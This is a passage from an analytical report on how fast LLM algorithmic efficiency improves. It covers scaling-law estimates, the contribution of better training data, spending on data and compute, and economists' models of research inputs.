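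The error may also have made progress in using data look too fast. In the experiments behind the Chinchilla formula, where the algorithm stays fixed, β is about 0.37, but in the 2024 study it is 0.04. The rate of progress in using data is h/β, so if β is nine times too low, the rate is nine times too high. With the same h, efficiency in using data would grow by about 10 percent a year under the experimental β, compared with 2.5-fold a year under the study's β. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two studies differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the mismatch and attributed it to the range of their data. Most of their models used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where scaling laws with quite different exponents look much alike.

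In the 2026 essay, Ho calls Whitfill's point "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" but still thinks progress is probably several-fold a year. One reason is that different approaches give similar answers. Another is that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a multiple-choice exam after training with about the same compute, which works out to a 2- to 5-fold saving in compute each year. Ho also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in 2025 guessed about fourfold a year.

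Amodei's guess may be the weakest of these. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that fourfold a year for seven years would be a 16,000-fold gain, and suggests that the guess may count some hardware gains twice. For example, if expanding a cluster makes it less efficient and engineers then restore its efficiency, a company might record their fix as a better algorithm, even though the only net change is more chips.

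The estimates based on model families are a better reply to Whitfill because they largely avoid the problem. They measure the effect of compute among models trained with the same recipe, so differences in skill cannot distort that measurement, and they still give gains of 6-fold and 3.5-fold a year. Whitfill is the first author of the lower estimate. But these estimates depend on a handful of families, and the results for two of them differ by a factor of five.

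### A few large changes and many small ones

A tenfold efficiency gain every year is hard to reconcile with the changes researchers made. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient, but Ho notes that the two designs are not that different. Better data probably explains part of the gap. To look for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues tested the algorithms themselves.

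Their single-component tests found small gains. Besides the factors of 1.44 for rotary encoding and 1.67 for AdamW, they measured 1.17 for a newer activation function (the simple curve each network unit applies to its input) and 1.87 for rescaling the network's internal numbers before each layer instead of after it. Different schedules for lowering the learning rate during training changed the result by less than 5 percent.

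The gains from individual changes also overlap. Multiplying them together gives a predicted 21.7-fold efficiency gain for the modern transformer over an LSTM, but Gundlach and colleagues measured only a 7.9-fold gain when they compared the complete models. For the changes made since the original transformer, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain was 1.33-fold. This is probably because modern components work well together, so putting an old part into a modern network reduces efficiency more than that part did in its original network.

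For improvements the tests left out, other researchers estimate gains of about 2-fold from mixture-of-experts designs (which use only some of the weights on each token), 3-fold from better data, and 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9-fold gain gives a total of 76-fold. The 2024 study's figure of 22,000-fold is about 290 times larger.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, with up to 20.5 million and 29 million weights, to see whether the gain changes with scale. They took 1.9 as the loss that no model can avoid and fitted

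Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2/C^0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7/C^0.067

The transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases because its exponent is larger. The gain at a loss of 5.3 can be found by setting the left side to 3.4 and solving both equations for C. The transformer needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and the LSTM about 8.5 × 10¹⁵, roughly 7 times as much. At a loss of 4.4, they need 3.4 × 10¹⁶ and 8.4 × 10¹⁷, a ratio of roughly 25. Gundlach and colleagues report ratios of 7.9 and 29, and the difference is probably due to rounding in the published constants.

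Most of the other changes save about the same fraction of compute at any scale. A transformer with its newer components removed had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, and replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent barely changed the exponent either.

The study's only other scale-dependent innovation was the switch from Kaplan's advice on network size to Chinchilla's. Gundlach and colleagues used the formulas to calculate its gain, without new training runs. The gain rises from about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP to 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 7 at 10²³, because Kaplan's advice gives large networks too little training text.

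They used 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, their reconstruction assigns a factor of 352 to the move from LSTMs to transformers sized by Kaplan's rule, 3.7 to the Chinchilla correction and about 2.6 to everything else. The total, calculated before rounding, is 3,360. Since the factors multiply, their shares have to come from logarithms:

(log 352 + log 3.7) / log 3,360 = (2.55 + 0.57) / 3.53 = 0.88

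The transformer and the Chinchilla correction together account for 88 percent of the logarithmic gain, and the transformer alone accounts for 72 percent. The factor of 3.7 relies on the original Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. The corrected constants lower it to about 2.4. This would not change the 88 percent, because the calculation subtracts the efficiency lost under Kaplan's rule from the transformer's gain and then adds the same amount back as the Chinchilla correction.

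A 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 averages 2.1-fold a year. The 22,000-fold figure is 6.5 times as large, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest the difference could come from data, tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in their exponents.

### How far the reconstruction reaches

The reconstruction's obvious weakness is that it extends the fitted lines nearly five orders of magnitude beyond the largest training runs in the study, which used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the six-FLOP rule. Over that distance, small errors in the slopes produce large errors in the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in each direction, holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent innovations accounted for most of the gain throughout, so the finding that a few changes dominate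 is more reliable than the estimated total of 3,360.

The LSTM runs are a particular worry because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little about scaling LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. It is also unclear how many developers followed Kaplan's rule. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the study as conclusive proof that algorithmic progress favors large scales. That seems too strong for experiments that took three days on eight older graphics chips, although the measured gain did more than triple over the range of scales tested.

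The falling cost of reproducing GPT-2 provides a rough check on Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 2.1-fold a year. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and a recent program called nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. Cheaper hardware explains about 6-fold of this 600-fold saving, which leaves 100-fold over seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is close to the 2.1 estimate, although it comes from a single small model and includes the effect of better data.

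### Why the rate depends on the reference model

If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, the measured rate of algorithmic progress can be high even without new algorithms. Under the fitted lines, this advantage rises roughly as the cube root of training compute. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, and the cube root of 4.1 is 1.6. So a developer who trained the same transformer every year with 4.1 times as much compute would appear to improve its algorithms by about 60 percent a year, measured against an LSTM.

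A yearly rate of algorithmic progress means little unless it comes with a reference model and an amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues report a yearly rate of 63 percent for transformers with a mixture-of-experts design. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the same series of models has a constant gain of about a factor of 2, so its rate of progress is zero. Both figures are correct because they use different reference models.

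The estimates in the table don't account for this. The statistical models assume that an innovation saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, and the fixed-capability comparisons include too few models to test that assumption. Some of the progress the estimates attribute to the passage of time may be a delayed benefit of larger training runs. If so, slower growth in compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress, and small developers would have gained much less from the past decade of research than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

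The usual formula sets capability equal to A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme alternative, min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only until A reaches T. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect unless T also increases. The truth probably lies between the two formulas. Where it lies matters for forecasts of AI that improves itself, because such a system might produce many algorithmic ideas but have a fixed supply of chips.

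### What the estimates leave out

A count of FLOP misses some valuable work. FlashAttention, a faster way to run the transformer's central calculation, saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. Other methods make training less likely to fail, let a model handle much longer texts or teach it to follow instructions. Benchmarks can instead overstate progress if developers tune their models to the tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared benchmarks whose results developers publish with benchmarks they ignore, and found that models did only slightly better on the published ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

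Post-training is a much bigger gap, and Ho and colleagues deliberately excluded it in 2024. The later estimates include part of its effect because benchmark scores come from finished models. But developers publish hardly any figures for post-training compute, and without those figures nobody can work out how much less post-training compute a given improvement takes each year.

Most of the available estimates are of one-time gains. Tom Davidson and colleagues found in 2023 that individual post-training techniques were each worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that the first reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to about 10 times the compute on tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics. That is comparable to the gain from the transformer, which Ho and colleagues put at 7 times (95 percent interval: 3 to 46). The only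 yearly rate in Ho's survey is Anthropic's informal estimate of a threefold gain, for which the company gave no reasoning.

Reasoning models also make algorithmic progress harder to measure, because a comparison based on training compute counts the benefit of their extra inference compute but not the compute itself. The gains from better algorithms may again depend on scale. In reinforcement learning experiments that Ho cites, better algorithms changed the slope of the training curves, so results from a small trial could be badly misleading about how a method would perform in a large run. Ho's guess of 10-fold a year is meant to cover post-training, but almost no public data supports that part of the estimate.

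## Better training data

Two models with the same design and compute budget can perform very differently if one was trained on better data. Most estimates of software progress combine this effect with the effect of better algorithms. Separating the two matters for forecasts because the supply of human-written text is limited, and more careful curation doesn't add to it.

### Filtering and mixing

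Training on a token takes the same compute whether it comes from spam or from a physics textbook. If a network learns nothing from half of a corpus (a collection of training text), removing that half lets the developer reach the same loss with half the compute. Early filters followed simple rules, but many developers now train a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model. A very strict filter leaves little text, though, so a large training run has to repeat it many times, and the model learns less from each repetition.

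The best mix of sources depends on the tasks the developer cares about. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the benchmark scores of 92 open models from their size and number of training tokens. Adding details of each model's design and data improved the predictions by 3 to 28 percent, depending on the benchmark. A corpus with 15 to 25 percent code was the best compromise between language and programming tasks. These are correlations among models that differ in many ways, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled trial.

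Some claims about data curation are overstated. Stanford HAI attributes the results of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, to careful data selection alone, but it is a reasoning model, so post-training deserves some of the credit. Stanford HAI also calls the model comparable on several benchmarks to Grok 4, which has an estimated 90 or so times as many weights. But Stanford HAI's chart for a 2025 mathematics contest shows OLMo 3 at 78.1 percent and the leading models above 90.

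### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data is text that a model has written. In the largest public test of it in pre-training, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights. They used a 7-billion-weight model to rewrite ordinary web pages in clearer English or as questions and answers, and to write "textbooks" from scratch. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds original pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on original pages alone. Rewritten pages alone gave no speedup, and textbooks alone did worse than web pages.

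The baseline was unfiltered web text, so good filtering might have achieved part of this gain. Generating the text also takes compute. Running a network takes about two FLOP per weight for each token, so a generator with 7 billion weights uses 14 billion FLOP to produce a token, while training a 1-billion-weight model on that token takes only 6 billion. If a third of the corpus is synthetic and is used to train only one model of that size, a fivefold saving shrinks to less than threefold. For a model with a trillion weights, the compute used for generation would be trivial by comparison, but Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated less synthetic text.

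In distillation, the weaker "student" model can learn from the stronger "teacher" model's written answers or, if the developer has access to them, from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. The probabilities carry more information. A sentence shows only that the next word was "doctor", while a teacher might give "doctor" 60 percent and "physician" 30 percent. Those numbers also help the student learn that the words are near-synonyms.

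Suppose a student trained with 10²⁴ FLOP matches an older model that took 10²⁵. This usually counts as a tenfold efficiency gain, even if the teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Whoever trains the student does save compute, but the saving depends on someone having trained the teacher. Rewriting web pages probably works differently. Kang and colleagues found that generators with more than about 8 billion weights did not necessarily produce better training text, which suggests that the gain comes more from the form of the text than from the generator's knowledge.

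### Expert work and reinforcement-learning environments

In post-training, developers pay specialists to write difficult questions, work through the answers and grade models' responses. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

Reinforcement learning also needs environments for a model to practice in. An environment contains a task, a simulated setting such as a copy of a shopping website, and a verifier, which is a program or rubric that scores the result. A model can learn a new skill from a new environment without any change to its network or training algorithm. In July 2026 Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, bought Deeptune, a maker of such environments (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

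Faulty verifiers reward the wrong behavior. OpenAI checked 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark built much like a training environment, and found substantial faults in 59.4 percent of them, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on China's data companies.

### Millidge's argument

In August 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that data accounts for most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. The argument has four premises:

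1. Forecasters divide progress into compute and a remainder. They call the remainder "algorithmic", although it includes every improvement in data.
2. Few recent changes to algorithms had a large effect. The main exceptions are reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and "mid-training", a stage between pre-training and post-training that uses specially chosen data. Both depend heavily on good datasets.
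3. Data changed enormously over the same period. Developers moved from barely filtered web pages to synthetic and expert-written material aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure.
4. Models with nearly the same design now perform very differently. Alibaba's Qwen3 is far better than Meta's Llama 2, although Millidge considers their architectures and training setups practically identical.

The first premise is correct, and the second fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most individual changes to the transformer brought small gains. The fourth is weaker than it looks because Qwen3's datasets are larger as well as better, as Millidge notes, and training a network of the same size on more text takes more compute. Millidge presents the whole argument as a judgment from experience and gives no detailed measurements.

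The third premise also makes it less clear what a higher score means. Millidge compares the improvement to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the 20th century, and to a child whose parents have prepared it for one exam since birth. If developers have to cover every skill separately, progress will be slow and expensive. This possibility made Millidge somewhat less optimistic about rapid progress. A reply on LessWrong suggests instead that companies could keep finding valuable skills that models lack, build environments for them and automate most jobs that way. The disagreement depends on how much each new skill costs to teach and how far training on one skill improves others, and neither side has good figures for either.

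Several readers cited Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of algorithmic progress, some to support Millidge's view and some to dispute it. A coauthor replied that the paper can't settle the question because it measures loss on a fixed text, and data may affect benchmark scores quite differently.

### Patel and Han's experiment

To test directly where the gains come from, Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. In September 2026, Patel and Han published a small version of this test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe (the network design plus the training settings) and one public corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The corpora range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the whole web.

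They trained the combinations with five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, using the same tokenizer throughout and choosing the best network size for each budget. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions, because loss on a fixed text would have favored whichever corpus resembled that text. The table gives the combinations' compute-equivalent gains, measured at equal scores.

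| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Gain per year | Range per year (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0× | 1.51× | 1.45× to 1.57× |
| Model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× | 1.19× to 1.29× |
| Both together | about 15× | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |

Data thus produced 3.24 times as large a gain as model recipes. The joint figure of 15 comes from compounding 1.57 over six years.

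Later datasets were not always better. The Pile, for example, did worse than OpenWebText. It includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, which Patel and Han suggest did little to help models answer English multiple-choice questions. They expect the Pile to do better than OpenWebText in larger training runs because it contains much more text.

### Why the separate gains do not multiply

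If the two gains were independent, the joint gain should be their product, about 44, which is three times the actual joint gain. Yet Patel and Han found that the effects were mostly independent when measured in benchmark points. They modeled the scores of 49 combinations of recipe and corpus, trained with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, as an average plus one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus. This model explained 88 percent of the variance.

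Both findings can be true because the amount of compute a point is worth varies. Suppose new data adds 8 points at any compute budget and a new recipe adds 4, so together they add 12. The compute gain is the factor by which the budget can shrink before those added points are lost. If the first tenfold cut in compute loses 8 points and the next loses 16, new data alone gives a compute gain of 10, and the new recipe alone gives 10^(4/8), or about 3.2. With both, the first 8 points allow a tenfold cut, but the other 4 allow a further cut of only 10^(4/16), or about 1.8. The joint gain is therefore about 18, although the separate gains multiply to about 32.

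Effects that add in score points multiply in compute only if every combination's score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope. This condition can fail if the lines curve or if an innovation's benefit depends on scale. A 15-fold gain means that the 2025 combination needed only about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the 2019 one, and modern recipes may help less in such a small run. Random error probably doesn't fully explain the gap between the separate and joint gains, because even at the low ends of their ranges the separate gains multiply to about 26 over six years, while the high end of the joint range is 20. However, Patel and Han warn that the true uncertainty about recipes is larger than these ranges because they could only partially tune the settings.

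The puzzle also weakens the 3.24 ratio, because the gain credited to data depends on whether the data or the recipe is added first. If all three gains start from the 2019 combination, adding the new data first produces a 12-fold gain, and the recipe then adds only a factor of 1.25. Adding the recipe first produces a 3.7-fold gain, and the data then adds a factor of about 4. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for more than half of the joint gain in both orders, with 92 percent in the first and 52 percent in the second.

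### From small runs to the frontier

Patel and Han's largest compute budget was about 50 million times smaller than Grok 4's. They expect data quality to matter less in larger models, which have enough capacity to absorb poor text along with good. Under the 20-to-1 rule, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a network of about 290 million weights on 6 billion tokens, so even the smallest corpus would have been large enough. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the value of more text, which is a pressing concern for frontier developers. It also leaves out synthetic data, expert-written material and all of post-training.

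Small runs may understate the value of model recipes even more. Patel and Han argue that many design changes were valuable mainly because they made large runs possible. As networks grow, training can become unstable, chips can run out of memory, and communication between chips slows the work. Mixture-of-experts designs, FlashAttention and better placement of the steps that rescale a network's internal numbers all help with such problems. A change that keeps a frontier run from failing may save no compute in a small run that would have succeeded without it.

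Their joint rate of 1.57 a year is about half Ho and colleagues' threefold estimate, partly for these reasons. The experiment supports Millidge on small-scale pre-training, but it does not show whether data also contributed more than algorithms at the frontier.

### Whether text will run short

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, projected that sometime between 2026 and 2032, developers would train models on about as much text as all public human writing contains. Under the 20-to-1 rule, the text a run needs grows with the square root of its compute, so fivefold annual growth in compute requires 2.2 times as much text each year. For a run of Grok 4's size, the rule gives about 41 trillion tokens. Developers who train small networks for longer need more. According to lecture slides by Tramel (2026), mixture-of-experts models also need more text than their active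 weights suggest, and repeated text harms their performance more.

The supply of human-written text is not keeping up with demand. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that AI has generated over half of newly published online content since January 2025. Companies are therefore turning to text that isn't public. Amazon licensed the *New York Times* archive in 2025, and Mercor has sought to buy the chat logs, emails and code of failed start-ups, according to Sina's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026).

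Researchers disagree about whether synthetic text can fill the gap. Vintage Data's *Synthetic pretraining* (2026) describes a general switch to synthetic data, with synthetic sources approaching trillions of tokens. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, describes a shortage of good web text as routine and rewriting as workable, though difficult and potentially very expensive for large models. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for a shortage of real text in pre-training.

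An older worry is "model collapse", in which models that learn from other models' output gradually lose the variety of human writing. Kang and colleagues saw no such decline with rewritten web pages but did see signs of it with synthetic textbooks. They tested only one round of training on model-written text, but text from many generations of models is now accumulating on the web.

Another LessWrong reply to Millidge suggests that developers ran out of data some time ago and began making more. Capabilities have kept improving despite a shortage of web text, which partly supports this. But much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning, which could be hiding a slowdown in pre-training. The missing experiment would expand a limited human corpus with synthetic text, then compare training on it with training on repeated human text and on new human text, at near-frontier scale.

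### What companies spend on data

Millidge estimated in 2025 that Scale AI and Surge AI, two data suppliers, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI developers. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that Mercor, another supplier, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from companies that build foundation models. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion in October 2026.

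Developers still spend far more on compute than on data. Anthropic alone spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). All model developers together paid the data supplier Mercor about 6 percent of that amount. The Mercor figure excludes other suppliers, developers' own data staff and the compute used to generate synthetic text, while Anthropic's figure includes the cost of serving customers. China's six largest developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms, according to a *Forbes* estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). There is no separate figure for environments.

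Even a complete total of spending on data would not show how much data contributes to progress, because filtering can be cheap and valuable, while an expensive dataset may teach a model nothing new. Huxiu reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a work task. Chinese developers have begun to train models with and without purchased data to see whether it was worth the price, and have blacklisted some suppliers as a result. These trials measure the contribution of data directly, but the companies that run them have little reason to publish the results.

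## Researchers and the experiments they run

Better algorithms and data come from research, whose two main inputs are people and compute for experiments. Economists have tried to measure how much each input contributes and how well one can substitute for the other.

### Estimating the exponents from payrolls

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, applied the simplest production function to about five decades of AI research:

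Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is the output of AI research, K is the stock of computing power, and L is the number of people doing the research. A is a constant that accounts for the units.

The exponents come from payroll data. Suppose a company has $100 to spend, and a unit of either input costs $1. Spending $50 on each gives an output of 50 (leaving A aside), while spending $20 on computing and $80 on staff gives about 61, the most this formula allows. A company that spends its money well therefore divides its budget in proportion to the exponents, so an economist can infer the exponents from the budget. Douglas and Verstyuk used the American industry that official statistics call "scientific research and development services". In 2017, pay took about 80 percent of its value added, which is what an industry earns after paying other industries for materials and services. Douglas and Verstyuk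 assigned the remaining 20 percent to computing. In the American economy as a whole, pay took about 55 percent.

For K, they added up American investment in computers, converted it into computing power at each year's prices and subtracted depreciation. For L, they counted people employed as computer systems analysts and computer scientists. Both series cover far more than AI, which is not a problem as long as AI's share of each stays constant. They measured output with AI papers, AI patents, chess ratings, two well-known benchmarks and an index they built from results on 8,858 combinations of task and dataset.

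Computing power (K) doubled roughly every two years, so K^0.2 grew by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, in the same time. At that rate, output doubles after five two-year periods, or ten years. Papers and patents also doubled about every ten years.

This result leaves out the growth in staff. With an exponent of 0.8, even 2 percent annual growth in L would cut the time output takes to double from ten years to about eight. Douglas and Verstyuk do include staff in the curve they plot. Papers and patents mostly lie above that curve in the early decades and below it in the last one, so it is probably a little too steep for them. It is much too flat for the benchmark index, which doubled every 2.5 to 3 years.

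Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing has grown, which would contradict the assumption that this share is constant. Nvidia's revenue equaled 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18 percent in 2022. They also find it encouraging that 0.2 is close to the exponents in scaling laws, which range from about 0.05 to 0.15. The similarity may well be a coincidence, because a scaling law describes the error of one kind of model, while their formula describes the output of a whole field.

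### What AI companies spend on people and computing

The 80 percent payroll share comes from ordinary research organizations, and AI companies spend very differently. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) starts from OpenAI's 2024 budget, and Epoch AI has compiled figures for Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Company and period | Research compute | Staff | Compute as a share of the two |
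|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1 billion | $700 million | 59% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | at most $2.9 billion | at least 59% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 75% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 72% |

Anthropic's staff figure includes other expenses that Epoch AI could not separate, and both Anthropic figures come from press reports. The staff costs also cover people who do no research, so computing's true share of research spending is probably higher. When Ho and Whitfill counted only OpenAI's research staff, included the staff's company stock and used a broader definition of research, computing's share rose from 59 to about 75 percent. They settled on the midpoint, 67 percent.

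Payroll statistics would have missed much of this even if they had covered AI companies. MiniMax rents all its research compute, and national accountants treat such rent as a purchase from another industry, so they subtract it when calculating value added.

With an exponent of 0.67 for computing, output would double every three years if computing power doubled every two and staff numbers stayed the same. That is close to the pace of Douglas and Verstyuk's benchmark index, but the match is weak evidence for the exponent because AI's rising share of computing would also speed up the index. Still, the 0.2 exponent clearly doesn't describe a frontier company, and a forecast that used it would badly understate how much output such a company loses when it can't get chips.

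### Where the research compute goes

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of this computing goes into the models that companies release. Final training runs took 9.6 percent of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 22.6 percent for MiniMax, which spent $141 million over a year, and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, which spent $216 million. The rest paid for trials at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

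MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP behind each released model and converted them into dollars, assuming that chips rent for roughly $1.50 to $3 an hour each and run well below their peak speed. They compared each company's spending with the estimated cost of the models it released about three months later, because companies pay for the work before the release.

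The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40 percent of its training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2 percent, but that is too low because the total still includes research on video. All three shares are also shares of spending. Final runs use a larger share of the FLOP than of the dollars, because experiments leave chips idle more often while engineers fix bugs or restart failed jobs. Still, final runs would have to cost several times the estimates to make up most of the spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a similar ratio for the open OLMo 3 models.

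Companies behind the frontier would presumably experiment less, because they can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. Denain and Wu draw no conclusion, because they compare only three companies and the margins of error are so wide.

Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their experimental compute. OpenAI's 2024 budget reportedly allotted three dollars to "training" for every dollar to "research", yet Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs cost only about $500 million. Most of the training money therefore seems to have gone to runs that never became products. It may have paid for large models that disappointed, thousands of small trials, or the generation of training text. If a few abandoned large runs took most of the money, ordinary trials are cheap and a company could give every researcher plenty of them, but if ordinary trials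 took most of it, new researchers would soon be waiting for chips.

### Doubling the researchers and keeping the chips

If a company doubles its research staff but buys no chips, each researcher can use half as much compute. The researchers might make up for this by choosing experiments more carefully and running smaller ones, in which case people can substitute for compute. But if every promising idea needs a large experiment before anyone can trust it, the new staff will produce more ideas but have to wait to test them, in which case people and compute are complements.

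The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures where a company lies between these cases. It is the percentage by which a company that minimizes its costs raises its ratio of compute to staff when staff become one percent more expensive relative to compute. Inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes and inputs with σ below 1 are complements. At exactly 1, the general formula turns into the kind that Douglas and Verstyuk used, in which budget shares never change. For equally important inputs, the general formula is

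F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where F is research output. The table shows how much F rises when staff grow from a starting point of K = L and the chips stay the same.

| σ | Output with twice the staff | Output with 1,000 times the staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46× | 266× |
| 1 | 1.41× | 32× |
| 0.5 | 1.33× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

For a doubling, the first three rows differ little, which is one reason σ is hard to estimate from historical data. No company will hire a thousand times as many people, but the right-hand column becomes relevant if AI systems do researchers' work.

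### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and fitted

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is average pay and r is the price of compute. (They also gave each company its own constant.) The result was σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute had become much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies had raised their compute per employee by an even larger factor, so the two look like strong substitutes.

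If a trial has to be fairly close in size to a frontier model to be informative, it may be better to count near-frontier experiments than FLOP. Whitfill and Wu measured this number as research compute divided by training compute, which adds a term for training compute to the equation. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that staff are useless without a matching number of experiments.

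The two answers differ because FLOPs got cheaper while experiments got more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on FLOPs as the price fell, as they would with a good substitute for staff. But frontier models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier-size experiment rose faster than pay. Measured in experiments, companies were spending a growing share of their money on something that was getting more expensive, as they do when they can't manage with less of it.

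Neither number is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That ratio may be far too low, since their training figures come from released models, and Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research as on its final runs. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would not change, because the constant in the equation would absorb the error. But a ratio that changed over the years would distort both results.

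The assumption is especially damaging to the second estimate. If K is always a third of training compute, then ln(K/L) is the logarithm of training compute minus the logarithm of headcount, plus a constant. Training compute is then on both sides of the equation, so it mostly explains itself, leaving the relative price of staff and compute to explain only headcount. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that they have in effect held the number of frontier experiments constant and that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

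The first estimate is not robust either. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. The researchers describe all these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 implies complements rather than substitutes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they coauthored a year later, calls the findings inconclusive.

A cruder argument may be more persuasive. Compute per researcher has grown by orders of magnitude over the past decade. If research needed compute and researchers in fixed proportions, most of the extra chips would have been useless, and companies would probably not have kept buying them. So the strictest form of complementarity looks wrong for raw compute. The argument is much weaker against the version that counts near-frontier experiments instead, because the number of such experiments per researcher has probably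 changed far less.

### Ideas get harder to find

Even a company that can buy both inputs faces diminishing returns. Researchers find the easy improvements early, and later ones take more people and more trials. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes this with a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ / A^β

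A is software efficiency, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ is below 1 if extra researchers duplicate one another's work. Suppose both exponents are 0.5. Once efficiency has grown fourfold, the same effort produces half the growth rate, and the company has to quadruple its effort to restore it.

For efficiency to grow at a steady rate, E^λ must rise as fast as A^β. The return to research is therefore λ/β, which is 1 in the example. Even if the return is above 1, ideas still get harder to find as long as β is positive, so constant effort brings slower and slower progress. The value of 1 matters mainly when AI systems do the research, because better software then also increases the research effort.

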